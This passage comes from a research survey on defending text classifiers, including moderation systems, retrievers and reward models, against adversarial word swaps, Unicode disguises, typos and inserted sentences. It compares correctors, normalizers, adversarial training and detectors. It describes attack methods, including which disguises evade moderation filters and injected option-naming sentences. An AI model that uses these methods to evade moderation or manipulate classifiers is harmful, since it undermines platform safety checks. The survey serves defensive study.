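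All the scores in these tests are multiples of 1/277, so each comparison probably used 277 texts. With so few texts, a difference of a few points means little, but the gap between 74% and 18% is far too large to be noise. In this second estimate of its effect on clean text, ATINTER lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, or two texts out of 277, on both datasets.

Jiang and colleagues altered the texts before rewriting them, so the attack was not adaptive. TextFooler stops as soon as the classifier's answer changes, which leaves many texts only just misclassified, so almost any rewriting that restores one important word could reverse the result. Adaptive tests are also missing for related defences that randomly blank out or blur parts of a text and fill them in again. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) covers three of these for text classifiers and finds no published attack of the same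 kind that adapts to any of them.

### Three earlier defences under the same attack

Gupta and colleagues compared ATINTER with several earlier defences. Three of them show different ways to resist word replacement without restoring the original text.

Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *SHIELD*, retrain only the classifier's last layer, turning it into five small output layers that each score the text. The final score combines them:

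score = (1/5) · Σ αⱼ · wⱼ · sⱼ

Here sⱼ is the score from output layer j, wⱼ depends on how well that layer suits the text, and αⱼ is a partly random weight that changes from one query to the next. This noise can distort an attack program's estimate of which words matter. In experiments, SHIELD raised accuracy under 14 attacks by 15% to 70% on average, relative to the undefended classifiers. An attacker could presumably average out the noise by repeating each query.

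*SAFER* (2020) makes many copies of a text, replaces words in each copy with random synonyms, and averages the classifier's answers. If an attacker changes "funny" to "comical", the copies still contain much the same mix of synonyms, so the average changes little. This makes it possible to guarantee that swaps within a fixed set of synonyms won't change the answer. Goyal and colleagues note that the method works with any classifier. However, the classifier has to run on every copy, and in Bao and colleagues' tests, SAFER lowered BERT's clean accuracy on MR from 86.2% to 79.0%.

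Bao and colleagues' own defence, ADFAR, applies random replacement only to texts it flags as suspicious. They retrain the classifier on TextFooler attacks and add a second output that predicts whether a text has been attacked. ADFAR replaces about 30% of the words in a flagged text with common synonyms, starting with rare words, and classifies the text again. Accuracy on clean MR texts rose slightly, to 86.6%.

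ADFAR's scores under TextFooler differ enormously between the two papers:

| Dataset | No defence (Bao and colleagues) | ADFAR (Bao and colleagues) | No defence (Gupta and colleagues) | ADFAR (Gupta and colleagues) | ATINTER, same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 16.9 | 66.0 | 10.7 | 17.5 | 21.1 |
| SST-2 | 39.8 | 75.6 | 4.8 | 19.5 | 24.0 |
| MNLI | 11.3 | 67.8 | 1.1 | 10.5 | 16.1 |

The first two columns of scores are attacked accuracies and the last three are adversarial accuracies, but this difference can't explain the gap, because converting the last three to attacked accuracy would lower them further. The attack was evidently harsher in the later experiment, since the undefended classifier on SST-2 scored 4.8 instead of 39.8. Even allowing for that, ADFAR's recovery on SST-2 fell from 67% to 15%. The two teams may have used different limits on replacements or different versions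 of the attack program.

ATINTER leads ADFAR by 4 to 6 points when both are tested in the same experiment, but ADFAR's own published scores would put ADFAR about 45 to 52 points ahead. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) states that the field lacks comprehensive benchmarks for comparing defences across datasets.

Gupta and colleagues' experiment also compares a rewriter from another dataset with ADFAR, a defence that needs attacked training texts from each target dataset and a retrained classifier. On MR, the SST-2 rewriter beat ADFAR without needing either (29.3 against 17.5), though the doubts about overlap apply to this result. On MNLI, ADFAR did better (10.5 against 2.8).

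### Size and speed

Larger rewriters worked much better. Average adversarial accuracy rose from 21.9 with a 60-million-parameter T5 to 45.9 with a 3-billion-parameter one, or about 4 points for each doubling in size. Larger versions of T5 generally learn more about language in pretraining, so this may be a sign that general knowledge helps a rewriter, even though the extra Wikipedia sentences added little. Another possible explanation is that larger models learn more from the same attacks.

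The largest rewriter has about 27 times as many parameters as the standard version of BERT. A developer who can run it on every input could also use it as the classifier, and would want to know whether a classifier that large still needs the rewriter.

ATINTER is also slower than defences that don't rewrite the text. Gupta and colleagues measured 95 milliseconds per text, against 22 for SHIELD. ATINTER must generate the whole text token by token before the classifier can start, even when nothing needs changing, whereas SHIELD only adds a few small layers to the classifier. The delay may be acceptable for moderating live chat, but a system that processes millions of texts a day would need several times as much hardware.

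### One rewriter for several tasks

A developer with five tasks would currently need five ATINTER rewriters, each trained on its own set of attacked texts, to match the results from training and testing on the same dataset. Gupta and colleagues left a single rewriter trained for several tasks to future work.

The closest published system appears to be Jiang and colleagues', which uses small language models trained to imitate GPT-4o's rewrites of 10,000 general sentences. These rewriters scored higher than ATINTER on both SST-2 and AG News. They were not trained on attacks, so they are domain-agnostic in a different way from the rewriter Gupta and colleagues had in mind. Nobody seems to have trained one rewriter on attacks from several datasets and compared it with a separate rewriter for each. The comparison would need equal amounts of training data on both sides. Otherwise, the shared rewriter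 could score higher just because it was trained on more attacks, as may have happened with the SST-2 rewriter on MR.

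## Restoring disguised words in content moderation

Social networks use classifiers to find hate speech, spam and other posts that break their rules. Some users disguise words to get past the classifiers. *Toxicity Detection towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations* (2024) tested moderation services from Google and OpenAI, two large language models and several smaller classifiers on disguised posts. Accuracy fell by 10 to 45 percentage points, depending on the detector and the disguise. OpenAI's service scored 50.8%, close to guessing, when look-alike characters replaced ordinary letters.

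A corrector could undo such disguises, but ordinary posts are full of names, slang and abbreviations that look like errors. New words also appear daily, as *Adapting Sequence to Sequence models for Text Normalization in Social Media* (2019) points out, so a fixed word list would fail here as it did on science text. The disguises change too. *CRYPTEXT* (2023) describes a dictionary that groups over 2 million human-written word forms by sound and keeps growing with new posts from Reddit and Twitter.

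Some unusual spellings carry meaning. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* warns that standardising a text can remove traces of dialect that a task needs. Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation*, note that some people disguise their words to protect themselves from surveillance in repressive regimes. A corrector that restores those words helps whoever runs the classifier, including such a regime.

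### Undoing disguises with fixed rules

Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov (2022), in *Adversarial Text Normalization*, avoid most of these problems by correcting very little. Their Adversarial Text Normalizer, developed mainly at Meta, has no trained parts and makes three kinds of repair before the tokeniser reads the text:

1. It counts the punctuation marks inside each word. If there are too many and the word doesn't look like a web address, it replaces them with spaces and joins the single letters that remain, so "i.d.i.o.t" becomes "idiot".
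2. It looks up unusual Unicode characters, such as accented or decorative letters, in a table and replaces them with the keyboard characters they resemble.
3. It compares partly censored words with a list of toxic terms that users often censor, so "k!ll" becomes "kill".

The researchers tested the normalizer on hate speech and on natural language inference, the same three-way choice as in SNLI. Both test sets contain examples that people wrote to fool classifiers, and a program then added the disguises at random. The table averages the published scores of five models per task. On text without disguises, the averages were 74.1 for hate speech and 60.6 for inference, and the normalizer changed neither by more than 0.1.

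| Disguise | Hate speech | With normalizer | Recovery | Inference | With normalizer | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | 46.5 | 74.3 | 101% | 38.3 | 60.5 | 100% |
| Decorative fonts | 49.9 | 73.6 | 98% | 45.6 | 59.6 | 93% |
| Look-alike Unicode letters | 55.5 | 73.5 | 97% | 44.6 | 59.4 | 93% |
| Inserted punctuation | 48.5 | 57.9 | 37% | 33.3 | 41.3 | 29% |
| Inserted spaces | 48.3 | 51.7 | 13% | 36.4 | 37.4 | 4% |
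| Keyboard look-alikes ("tex7") | 53.9 | 54.2 | 2% | 43.6 | 43.3 | −2% |
| Typos | 59.6 | 59.6 | 0% | 45.4 | 45.3 | −1% |

Bitton and colleagues call the defence task-agnostic, and the table supports this for the character repairs, where recovery depends far more on the disguise than on the task. But the list of toxic terms, the only part made for moderation, played no role in the inference test, and both tasks used English text and the same attack program. Some models also needed less help, as invisible characters did not affect BERT's inference score, presumably because its tokeniser already discards them.

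### A test by people who could read the code

Ye and Le (2023) argue in *NoisyHate* that disguises made by programs lack some traits of those that people write. Bitton and colleagues therefore also asked a cybersecurity team to disguise hateful posts. The team used attacks they had seen online for the first half of the session, then received the normalizer's code and tried to get around it for the second half. The normalizer raised the average score on the resulting 98 posts only from 39.5 to 41.3.

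These scores are easy to misread. They fit a measure called macro-F1, which averages one F1 score for hateful posts and one for harmless posts. If every post is hateful, the harmless half is zero, and a classifier that finds a share r of the posts scores

score = r / (1 + r)

so even a perfect classifier scores only 50. Under this formula, all ten published scores convert to whole numbers of posts out of 98. On average, the five classifiers found about 65 posts without the normalizer and 69 with it. The team had used many typos and keyboard look-alikes, which the normalizer leaves alone.

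Scores on HateCheck, a set of test statements for hate speech classifiers, also never exceed 50. If those statements are all hateful, the same conversion implies that one classifier detected 97% of them when undisguised, 9% with invisible characters and 98% after normalization. In that case, neither set can be used to measure false alarms. The main hate speech test does include harmless posts, and the stable score on its undisguised text suggests that the normalizer rarely causes false alarms.

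### Retraining and computing cost

All the models in these experiments had already undergone adversarial training, so there is no comparison with an untreated one. The hate speech classifiers do differ in how many rounds of new adversarial examples they had learned from:

| Test text | One round | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised | 57.8 | 81.1 |
| Invisible characters | 35.0 | 49.0 |
| Invisible characters, normalized | 58.4 | 81.1 |
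| Keyboard look-alikes | 52.4 | 52.4 |

Retraining made the classifier much better at recognising hate speech. Most of that improvement disappeared when words were disguised by splitting them up, but the normalizer restored it. Bitton and colleagues recommend retraining to handle changes in wording and the normalizer's rules to handle changes in characters.

The normalizer processes about 77 texts per second on a server processor, or 13 milliseconds each. At that rate, a platform with a billion posts a day would need about 150 such processors. To add a new repair, a developer writes and tests one function, without collecting data or retraining a model. The researchers left out anything that requires knowledge of words because it would take too much computing time, so the normalizer does not correct typos.

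### Embeddings learned from a platform's posts

Bhalerao and colleagues tried to cover typos as well. They worked on "engagement bait", Facebook posts that ask readers for likes or comments, and sorted the disguises into ten types. Two sets of rules deal with five of them:

- The first removes characters inserted between all the letters of a word, whether spaces, invisible spaces or another repeated character.
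- The second replaces look-alike Unicode characters, and combinations such as "/\" for "A".

The other five are neighbouring-key typos, swapped letters, repeated or missing vowels, random spaces and random punctuation. The researchers developed Continuous Word2Vec (CW2V) for these. It gives similarly spelled words similar embeddings, the vectors a classifier takes as input.

CW2V first compares a word with about 385 reference words chosen from the platform's vocabulary. For two different words a and b, the similarity is

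similarity(a, b) = length of the shorter word / number of single-letter edits between them

"Like" and "lime" are four-letter words that differ by one edit, so their similarity is 4/1 = 4. Identical words score twice their length. A word's list of similarities to the reference words describes its spelling, and a small neural network turns this list into an embedding of 200 numbers. The network learns from which words appear near each other in 40,000 Facebook posts, so the embedding also reflects meaning. The program can compare any string with the reference words, so a new misspelling gets an embedding too.

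The drawback is that different words with similar spellings also end up close together. The researchers acknowledge that "probable" and "provable" would probably get the same spelling description. Confusing "like" with "lime" could matter in a classifier that looks for requests for likes.

To test the whole pipeline, they disguised every word longer than two letters in a randomly chosen way. The scores are AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random bait post above a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. FastText is an older method that builds a word's embedding from short sequences of its letters.

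| Classifier | Clean, no rules | Altered, no rules | Altered, with rules | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.713 | 0.612 | 0.649 | 37% |
| FastText, 5,000 posts | 0.761 | 0.632 | 0.723 | 71% |
| FastText, 10,000 posts | 0.790 | 0.635 | 0.751 | 75% |
| CW2V | – | – | 0.673 | – |

In their abstract, Bhalerao and colleagues compare CW2V with the rules to FastText without them. Under attack, CW2V's score fell from 0.70 to 0.67 and FastText's from 0.76 to 0.64. When both used the same rules, FastText scored higher on altered posts (0.723) than CW2V did on clean ones (0.704), even though FastText had learned from far fewer posts. CW2V lost slightly less to the attack, but it started from a lower score. The general rules therefore account for most of the measured protection, and the new embeddings have no clear advantage as input to a classifier.

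### Chinese disguises and a corrector that learns from its mistakes

Rules about letters help little in Chinese, where users often replace a word with another that sounds like it. *Breaking the Cloak!* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 垃圾 (lā jī, "rubbish"), which becomes 辣鸡 (là jī, "spicy chicken"). The two words share no characters, and both are correctly written. To connect them, a program needs the characters' pronunciations in pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese in Latin letters. It also has to account for regional accents, since some speakers merge "n" with "l" or "sh" with "s".

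Comparing words by sound alone produces false matches. A comparison that ignores tones and allows for accents matches 干净 (gān jìng, "clean") with 杠精 (gàng jīng, "troll"), so Ma and colleagues use a language model to check which word fits the sentence. Other disguises rely on shape, such as splitting 好 ("good") into its two component characters, 女子. Ordinary Chinese spelling correctors learn from accidental errors in standard text, not from deliberate disguises like these.

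*Learning from Mistakes* (Feng, Gu and colleagues, AAAI 2025) presents a corrector called LIMIT. Like ATINTER, it is a T5 model that rewrites the whole text, so it can shorten the text when it rejoins a character that was split in two. Because training only on prepared errors may not prepare the corrector for what it meets in use, LIMIT also learns from its own output. It generates 12 likely corrections for each training text, a program ranks them by their similarity to the original, and training teaches the model to prefer the higher-ranked ones.

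A further rule discourages unnecessary changes. When LIMIT chooses each output token yₜ for an input x, it adds a bonus for similarity to the input:

score = Σ [log p(yₜ | earlier output, x) + α · sim(yₜ, x)]

A larger α keeps the output closer to the input, and 0.5 worked best.

The table gives F1 scores for correction. PROTECT is an earlier corrector by some of the same researchers.

| Disguise | ATINTER | PROTECT | LIMIT |
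|---|---|---|---|
| Full pinyin | 61.2 | 82.1 | 84.6 |
| Pinyin initials | 35.6 | 57.7 | 63.5 |
| Split characters | 78.7 | 91.8 | 93.2 |
| Mixture of these | 41.3 | 71.2 | 81.2 |
| Mixture with insertions, deletions and others | 23.5 | 59.6 | 66.8 |

Pinyin initials are the hardest single type to restore because they leave so little information. For example, "nh" could be nán hái ("boy") or nǚ hái ("girl").

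Learning from mistakes, which features in the paper's title, added little on the first mixture, raising F1 from 75.2 to 75.6. The rule against unnecessary changes then raised it to 81.2. In the inference test, most of the gain came when training on mistakes was added. But the starting score in that test equals BERT's score with no corrector, so some of the gain may come simply from having a corrector.

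Better correction did not always help the classifier behind it:

| Chinese task | BERT, clean | Attacked | With LIMIT | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 66.6 | 65.4 | 66.0 | 50% |
| Matching questions | 75.1 | 72.4 | 72.4 | 0% |
| Inference | 80.8 | 77.5 | 79.1 | 48% |
| Long-text topics | 58.4 | 56.2 | 59.7 | 159% |
| Offensive speech | 93.1 | 80.5 | 82.4 | 15% |

The attack did little damage on the first four tasks, so their recovery figures are unreliable. On offensive speech, the one moderation task, the score fell by 12.6 points and recovered only 1.9. The recovery may have been small because Feng and colleagues trained the Chinese corrector on 300,000 altered passages from Wikipedia, which contains little of the slang and abuse found in offensive posts. They did not test this by training a version on such posts.

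LIMIT's effect on clean text is also uncertain. The paper reports identical accuracy on clean text with and without LIMIT for all five tasks, although LIMIT made 33 unnecessary corrections in a test of 1,000 texts. The researchers may have copied the undefended scores instead of running LIMIT on clean text.

### Moving to another platform or language

The normalizer's character table should work unchanged on another English-language platform, but the list of censored words would need an update, and the punctuation limit would need testing on posts with a lot of code or abbreviations. In other languages, the table could corrupt ordinary text. Removing the accent from Spanish "año" ("year") produces "ano" ("anus"), and replacing Cyrillic letters with their Latin look-alikes would garble Russian words.

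CW2V needs a sample of posts from the new platform, and the classifier needs labelled posts and training on the new embeddings. A developer who already has a classifier could use the two sets of rules alone. Counting letter edits suits other alphabetic languages, but it is not very informative for Chinese words, which often have just two characters.

LIMIT would probably need further training on altered posts from each new platform, and a new language requires a new model. Feng, Gu and colleagues (2024) describe separate Chinese and English versions in the appendix to their preprint, with different training texts and kinds of errors. The Chinese errors come from tables of similar sounds and shapes, while the English errors include synonyms and swapped letters.

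*Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) sets out 12 rules describing how users disguise Korean text. Language experts derived the rules from disguised text on sites such as Google Maps and Booking.com. Korean writing combines letters into syllable blocks, so users can change a single consonant, spell a word as it sounds or reorder the blocks. A multilingual classifier trained on undisguised Korean posts scored an F1 of 95.1 on such posts but only 53.7 on disguised ones.

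The rules also supplied training text for correctors, and the training partly carried over to real disguises. Lee and colleagues scored restored text from 0 to 100 by how closely its letter sequences matched the original's. Training raised the score of Qwen2.5, an open language model, from 15.3 to 36.3 on text disguised by the rules and from 11.4 to 22.0 on 144 real reviews. Native speakers scored 82.1 on a sample of the text disguised by the rules.

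## Training the protected model on attacked text

Bitton and colleagues recommended using fixed rules against disguised characters and retraining against changes in wording. Retraining a model on attacks, known as adversarial training, needs no corrector and adds no delay once the model is in use. But a model trained on one kind of attack may still fail on another. Recent experiments have mostly tested whether the training transfers to other attacks, and rarely whether it transfers to other domains.

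### The training loop

Adversarial training repeats three steps:

1. Attack the current model on its own training texts.
2. Add the altered texts that fooled it to the training data, with their original labels.
3. Train the model on the enlarged data, then return to step 1.

The loop has to repeat because each round changes the model. Misspellings that fooled the old weights may be harmless to the new ones, which have weak spots of their own. Written as a formula, the aim is

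min over θ of the average of [ max over x′ in P(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, x is a training text with label y, P(x) is the set of permitted versions of x, and L is the loss. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the version of x with the highest loss, and the developer solves the outer minimum by choosing weights that keep that loss low.

P(x) is usually too large to search completely, so the program trains on the worst version that its attack can find. A faster method, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes the tokens' vectors instead of the words. It moves the vectors a small distance in the direction that raises the loss, but the new vectors may not match any real word.

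Adversarial training ties a defence to one model and one dataset. The attacks come from a search against one model's weights, the labels come from one dataset, and the protection exists only in the retrained weights. A developer who changes the model or the task has to generate new attacks and retrain. The protection may extend to attacks missing from the training data, but in Pruthi and colleagues' experiment on film reviews it did not even extend to misspellings of words that were not misspelled in training.

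### Search engines and reward models

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, measured transfer between attacks in three kinds of model that give texts a score:

- A retriever scores the passages in a large collection against a search query.
- A reranker reads the query together with each of the retriever's best results and scores them again.
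- A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot.

In most of the tests, the attacker edits an irrelevant passage until it ranks first, or a worse answer until it outscores a better one. For training, the researchers made a copy of each text with a single alteration and added a penalty whenever the copy scored higher than the original:

penalty = w · max(0, s(x′) − s(x))²

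Here, s is the model's score and w sets the strength of the training. They trained separate models on simple edits (adding, dropping or swapping characters or words), on HotFlip swaps (which use the model's gradients to choose replacement tokens), and on inserted text such as unrelated sentences. They kept one attack out of training, which replaces words with suggestions from a masked language model (a model that predicts a hidden word from its context).

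The table shows the average number of edits each attack needed, so higher is better. A failed search counts as 512 edits, the limit. The last column shows how often an inserted sentence raised a good text's score, so lower is better.

| Model | Trained on | Simple edits | HotFlip swaps | Masked-word swaps (held out) | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | No attacks | 62.7 | 16.2 | 33.9 | 31.2% |
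| Retriever | Simple edits | 161 | 20.3 | 38.5 | 29.5% |
| Retriever | HotFlip swaps | 66.4 | 18.4 | 35.2 | 30.2% |
| Retriever | Inserted text | 63.8 | 16.0 | 33.9 | 10.2% |
| Reranker | No attacks | 122 | 61.8 | 87.6 | 21.1% |
| Reranker | Simple edits | 270 | 106 | 115 | 23.0% |
| Reranker | HotFlip swaps | 202 | 178 | 111 | 21.8% |
| Reranker | Inserted text | 112 | 52.4 | 82.5 | 0.20% |
| Reward model | No attacks | 97.9 | 93.8 | 48.6 | 2.33% |
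| Reward model | Simple edits | 256 | 176 | 71.4 | 1.79% |
| Reward model | HotFlip swaps | 226 | 258 | 76.2 | 2.04% |
| Reward model | Inserted text | 163 | 142 | 73.5 | 0.03% |

Training on simple edits gave some protection against the held-out swaps. The attack needed 14% more edits against the retriever, 31% more against the reranker and 47% more against the reward model, but it still succeeded at least 90% of the time against all three. Tamber and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.68 between the strength of this training and the retriever's resistance to the held-out swaps. This measures how consistently resistance rose with training, not the size of the gain, which was fewer than five edits.

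Training on edited text gave little protection against inserted sentences, and it made the reranker slightly more vulnerable to them. Training on inserted text also made the reranker slightly more vulnerable to edits, but it made the reward model much harder to attack that way. Tamber and colleagues don't explain this difference. The role itself may not be the cause, because the models used for the three roles also differ in underlying model, size and training data. The researchers reused only the training method across roles and trained a new model for each.

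A model trained on all these attacks and PGD came close to the best specialised model on most measures. For example, the combined reward model withstood 276 simple edits, 272 HotFlip swaps and 83.1 held-out swaps on average. Average performance on ordinary text rose by 0.7 points for the retriever and 0.9 for the reranker, and fell by 0.4 for the reward model.

These attacks allow far more than a few typos. In one example, a passage about trees ranked first for a question about caffeine only after 407 simple edits, which left half of it unreadable. In another, 113 masked-word swaps changed the text's meaning by adding a mention of coffee. Tamber and colleagues chose a large budget because smaller ones made a trained retriever look more robust than it was. The results therefore compare training methods under heavy attack and are only indirect evidence about small perturbations.

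### Attack families kept out of training

In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P (2026) held out whole families of attacks. They studied Laya, an open model that reads a text, a question and a list of named options, and gives each option a probability. It might sort a customer's message as positive, neutral or negative, and software may act on the answer without anyone checking it.

The control and treated models are both versions of Laya, fine-tuned on 2,818 ordinary training examples plus 761 extra ones. The extra examples were unchanged copies for the control model. For the treated model, they contained attacks from four families: two kinds of inserted sentence, character noise, and irrelevant filler. Attack success is the share of items answered correctly before the attack on which the attack changed the answer or, if it had a target, changed the answer to the attacker's choice.

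| Attacks | In training? | Control | Treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentences, training families | Yes | 20.0% | 0.4% |
| Inserted sentences, new families | No | 33.4% | 3.4% |
| Disguised sentences and floods that name an option | No | 15.1% | 6.6% |
| Altered or added answer options | No | 5.0% | 2.9% |
| Unicode tricks and new filler | No | 25.4% | 20.2% |

The treated model resisted new inserted sentences almost as well as those from the training families. Khan and P conclude that the model learned to resist the surface form, a sentence in the text that names an option, rather than any particular wording. In support of this, training on just one family reduced the attack success of new sentences by about 30 points, as much as training on all four did.

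Training only on irrelevant filler, which contains no instruction, still reduced success on the new sentences by 15.8 points, so the model may also have learned to give less weight to added text in general.

The last row averages a 7.4-point fall in attack success with new filler and a fall of only 3.0 points, from about 35%, with Unicode tricks. Poor transfer does not fully explain the smaller fall, since even a model trained only on character noise did just 5.8 points better on that same noise. Damage from character edits rose closely with the number of extra tokens they produced (a rank correlation of 0.96), and a few hundred training examples may be too few to teach a model so many new ways of splitting words.

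Unicode edits are also more like the perturbations that correctors target than inserted sentences are, because they do not change how people read the text. The fall from 33.4% to 3.4% is therefore evidence about a different problem, usually called prompt injection.

Fixed rules worked much better against character-level attacks, as they had for Bitton and colleagues. On an earlier fine-tuned version of Laya, one set of rules reduced the success rate of Unicode tricks from 34.9% to 1.5% without lowering clean accuracy. Khan and P wrote these rules knowing which attacks they would test, so this isn't a held-out result. Rules that they wrote from the training families alone reduced the success rate only to 23.7%.

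All these figures are averages over fixed attacks. If an attacker could try 34 held-out attacks on each item and keep whichever worked, the success rate against the treated model would rise from 5% to 58%. The test items and their labels came from language models, and each family contained only a few handwritten attacks. Khan and P trained each model only once. The control had already seen 109 examples with inserted instructions, so the experiment measures the benefit of additional attack training.

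### Detectors for one attack or for many

A developer can also leave the classifier as it is and train a second model to recognise attacks. The main comparison of specific and general detectors dates from the BERT era. In *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022) trained a separate detector for each of four attacks on each dataset, and one general detector on all four attacks and all datasets. They also tested the general detector on three other attacks. The table shows accuracy on SST-2, where half of the test texts were attacked. BertAttack and Alzantot replace words, while SCPN and GAN rewrite whole sentences.

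| Attack | General detector trained on it? | Specific detector | General detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Yes | 98.1 | 97.5 |
| TextBugger | No | – | 95.6 |
| TextFooler | Yes | 84.5 | 90.4 |
| BertAttack | Yes | 90.0 | 89.4 |
| Alzantot | No | – | 86.5 |
| SCPN | Yes | 91.0 | 95.0 |
| GAN | No | – | 89.2 |

Across all datasets, the general detector was more accurate in 10 of 15 direct comparisons. It also had more training data, which may explain the advantage better than the variety of attacks does. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that each new attack resembled one from training. Even so, the detector missed 24% of the texts from the Alzantot attack on SST-2, compared with 10% of those from TextFooler. Training and testing used the same datasets, and three of the four consist of film reviews, so the experiment tests transfer across attacks but not across domains.

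Judging by its precision and recall, the general detector also flagged 1% to 9% of unaltered SST-2 texts, depending on the sample. If one text in a hundred were an attack, most flagged texts would be unaltered. Like ADFAR, which it extends, the defence replaces words in a flagged text with random synonyms instead of rejecting the text, so these false alarms did little harm to clean accuracy on SST-2, which fell only from 92.6% to 92.4%.

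On SST-2, the defence recovered 64% of the accuracy lost to TextFooler and 61% of that lost to the unseen Alzantot attack. On MR, it recovered 71% of the accuracy lost to TextFooler, compared with 26% for adversarial training. An attack that averaged the classifier's answers over several random replacements lowered the defended accuracy by a further 2 to 7 points. ADFAR did far worse when Gupta and colleagues retested it, so these figures may also be too high.

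### Repairing the text at test time

Another method from the BERT era needs no training on attacks at all. McDermott, Yang and Mao (2023), in *Robustifying Language Models with Test-Time Adaptation*, argue that training makes a model robust only on the task it was trained for. Their method, Mask-Defense, instead repairs each text when it arrives:

1. It hides each word in turn and measures how unlikely BERT finds the actual word in that context.
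2. Starting with the least expected word, it looks for a replacement among BERT's 50 best guesses.
3. It accepts the likeliest guess that is close enough in meaning to the word in the text, and stops after three replacements.

In a football report, TextFooler changed "manager" to "governance" and "3-0 win" to "3-0 getting". Mask-Defense restored "manager" and changed "getting" to "victory", and the classifier again labelled the article as sport.

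The researchers used the same settings for news (AG News) and business reviews (Yelp). The middle columns show the share of successful attacks that the method reversed, which is roughly the recovery.

| Dataset | TextFooler reversed | PWWS reversed | Clean texts still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 79.0% | 68.8% | 98.2% |
| Yelp | 75.6% | 65.7% | 98.7% |

The results on the two datasets are within about 3 points of each other, even though the datasets differ in domain and task. But ATINTER lost most of its effect when Gupta and colleagues moved it from film reviews to news. Mask-Defense is less tied to one domain because BERT learned which words are likely from general text. A more technical domain would be a harder test, because BERT might also assign low probabilities to correct specialist terms.

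McDermott and colleagues prepared the attacks against the classifier alone, so the attacks were not adaptive. The method mostly reversed attacks that had only just changed the classifier's answer. On AG News under TextFooler, the classifier's average loss before repair was 1.28 for the attacks the method reversed and 2.24 for the others. An attacker could therefore keep replacing words after the answer changes, to make the attack harder to reverse. The method is also slow because BERT has to make a prediction for every word, and the Yelp reviews average 179 words.

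### Training in one domain and testing in another

Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 appear to train robustness in one text domain and test it under attack in another. The closest is a study of detectors of AI-written text, *Kill two birds with one stone*, by Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2025). They argue that an attack is a small domain shift, so the same training should help with both attacks and domain shifts. They trained a detector on scientific abstracts with random noise added to the text's vectors, and a second program adjusted the noise during training.

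The detector averaged 86.1% accuracy on unaltered text from seven new combinations of source and AI model, at least 5.55 points better than earlier methods. Some of these combinations changed only the AI model that wrote the text, so not all of them tested a new domain. The detector also withstood two kinds of attack better than the earlier methods did.

To support the argument, Zhou and colleagues show that noise can shift a model's internal representations of Reddit posts about as far as switching to text from another source does. But two shifts of the same size can go in different directions, so a model that resists one may not resist the other.

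*On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* covers three kinds of biased text: hate speech, political bias and gender bias. Models trained on one kind before the target kind were easier to attack in 25 of 30 comparisons than models trained only on the target, even though they were often more accurate on clean text. For example, BERT's accuracy on gender bias rose from 76.8% to 77.8%, but the attacks' success rate also rose, from 43.6% to 55.8%.

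The same researchers also trained BERT on all three kinds of text in sequence, with and without attacked texts. By the end, training on attacked texts had reduced the attack's success rate on gender bias from 33.1% to 26.4% but raised it on hate speech from 21.6% to 25.3%. BERT had trained on every kind of text in the test, so these results don't show how adversarial training carries over to an unseen domain.

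Other recent work tests models on a new attack in the same domain. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) trained detectors on text from one paraphrasing program and tested them on paraphrases by GPT-5.1. The detectors scored above 0.94, where guessing would score 0.5, but all the text came from one news dataset. Tamber and colleagues tested their retrievers and rerankers on finance, climate and medical text, but only without attacks, so their results don't show whether the protection carries over to those domains.

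Khan and P used familiar text to calibrate several checks for suspicious inputs to a 5% false alarm rate. The rate rose to between 8% and 18% on a new set of answer options and in other languages.

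## Large language models as correctors

A large language model can correct text without being trained for the task. The developer writes a prompt, such as "Correct the typos in this sentence and change nothing else", and the model returns a new version of the sentence as input for the classifier.

Using a large language model as the corrector avoids several limits of earlier correctors. Like ATINTER, the model has no fixed word list and can use the whole text as context, but it does not need attacked texts from the dataset it protects.

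A prompted model is only loosely domain-agnostic because, although nobody fits it to the protected domain, its broad training data probably included plenty of text from that domain. The data may even have included the test sets, since SST-2 and AG News have been online for years. Memorised texts could inflate the scores, as may have happened with ATINTER on MR.

### Changing words that were right

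A ScRNN with pass-through leaves unknown words alone, but a language model can replace any word, including a rare but correct one. The survey *Chinese Spelling Correction* (2025) reports that large language models often replace uncommon but correct expressions with more common ones, and that they also alter proper nouns and date formats. In one example, a typo had changed 升学宴 ("graduation party") to 生学宴. The model replaced the second character instead of correcting the first, producing 生日宴 ("birthday party"), which is fluent but describes a different event.

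Speech recognition has a similar problem. *LLM-based Generative Error Correction for Rare Words with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that correctors often choose words that make sense and ignore how the original words sounded. It proposes giving the model a simplified pronunciation of the transcript as well.

Telling a model to be careful may not be enough to prevent overcorrection. In grammar correction, *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025) describes overcorrected output as high in recall (it fixes many real errors) but low in precision (many of its changes are unnecessary). A smaller T5 corrector had high precision. When the researchers marked both systems' changes and asked a large model for the best version, overall performance fell.

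Not every unnecessary change harms a classifier, since replacing "film" with "movie" leaves a review as positive as before.

### Early prompts and the LLAMOS agent

Studnia, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Defense in the Era of Large Language Models*, tested prompts that warn the model about possible adversarial content, typo correction by neural models (including the language model itself), and fine-tuning on corrupted inputs. They report that robustness rose by up to 20%, though the typical gain may be smaller. For programming tasks, *Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks* (2023) tested prompts that ask the model to undo an adversarial change to the code.

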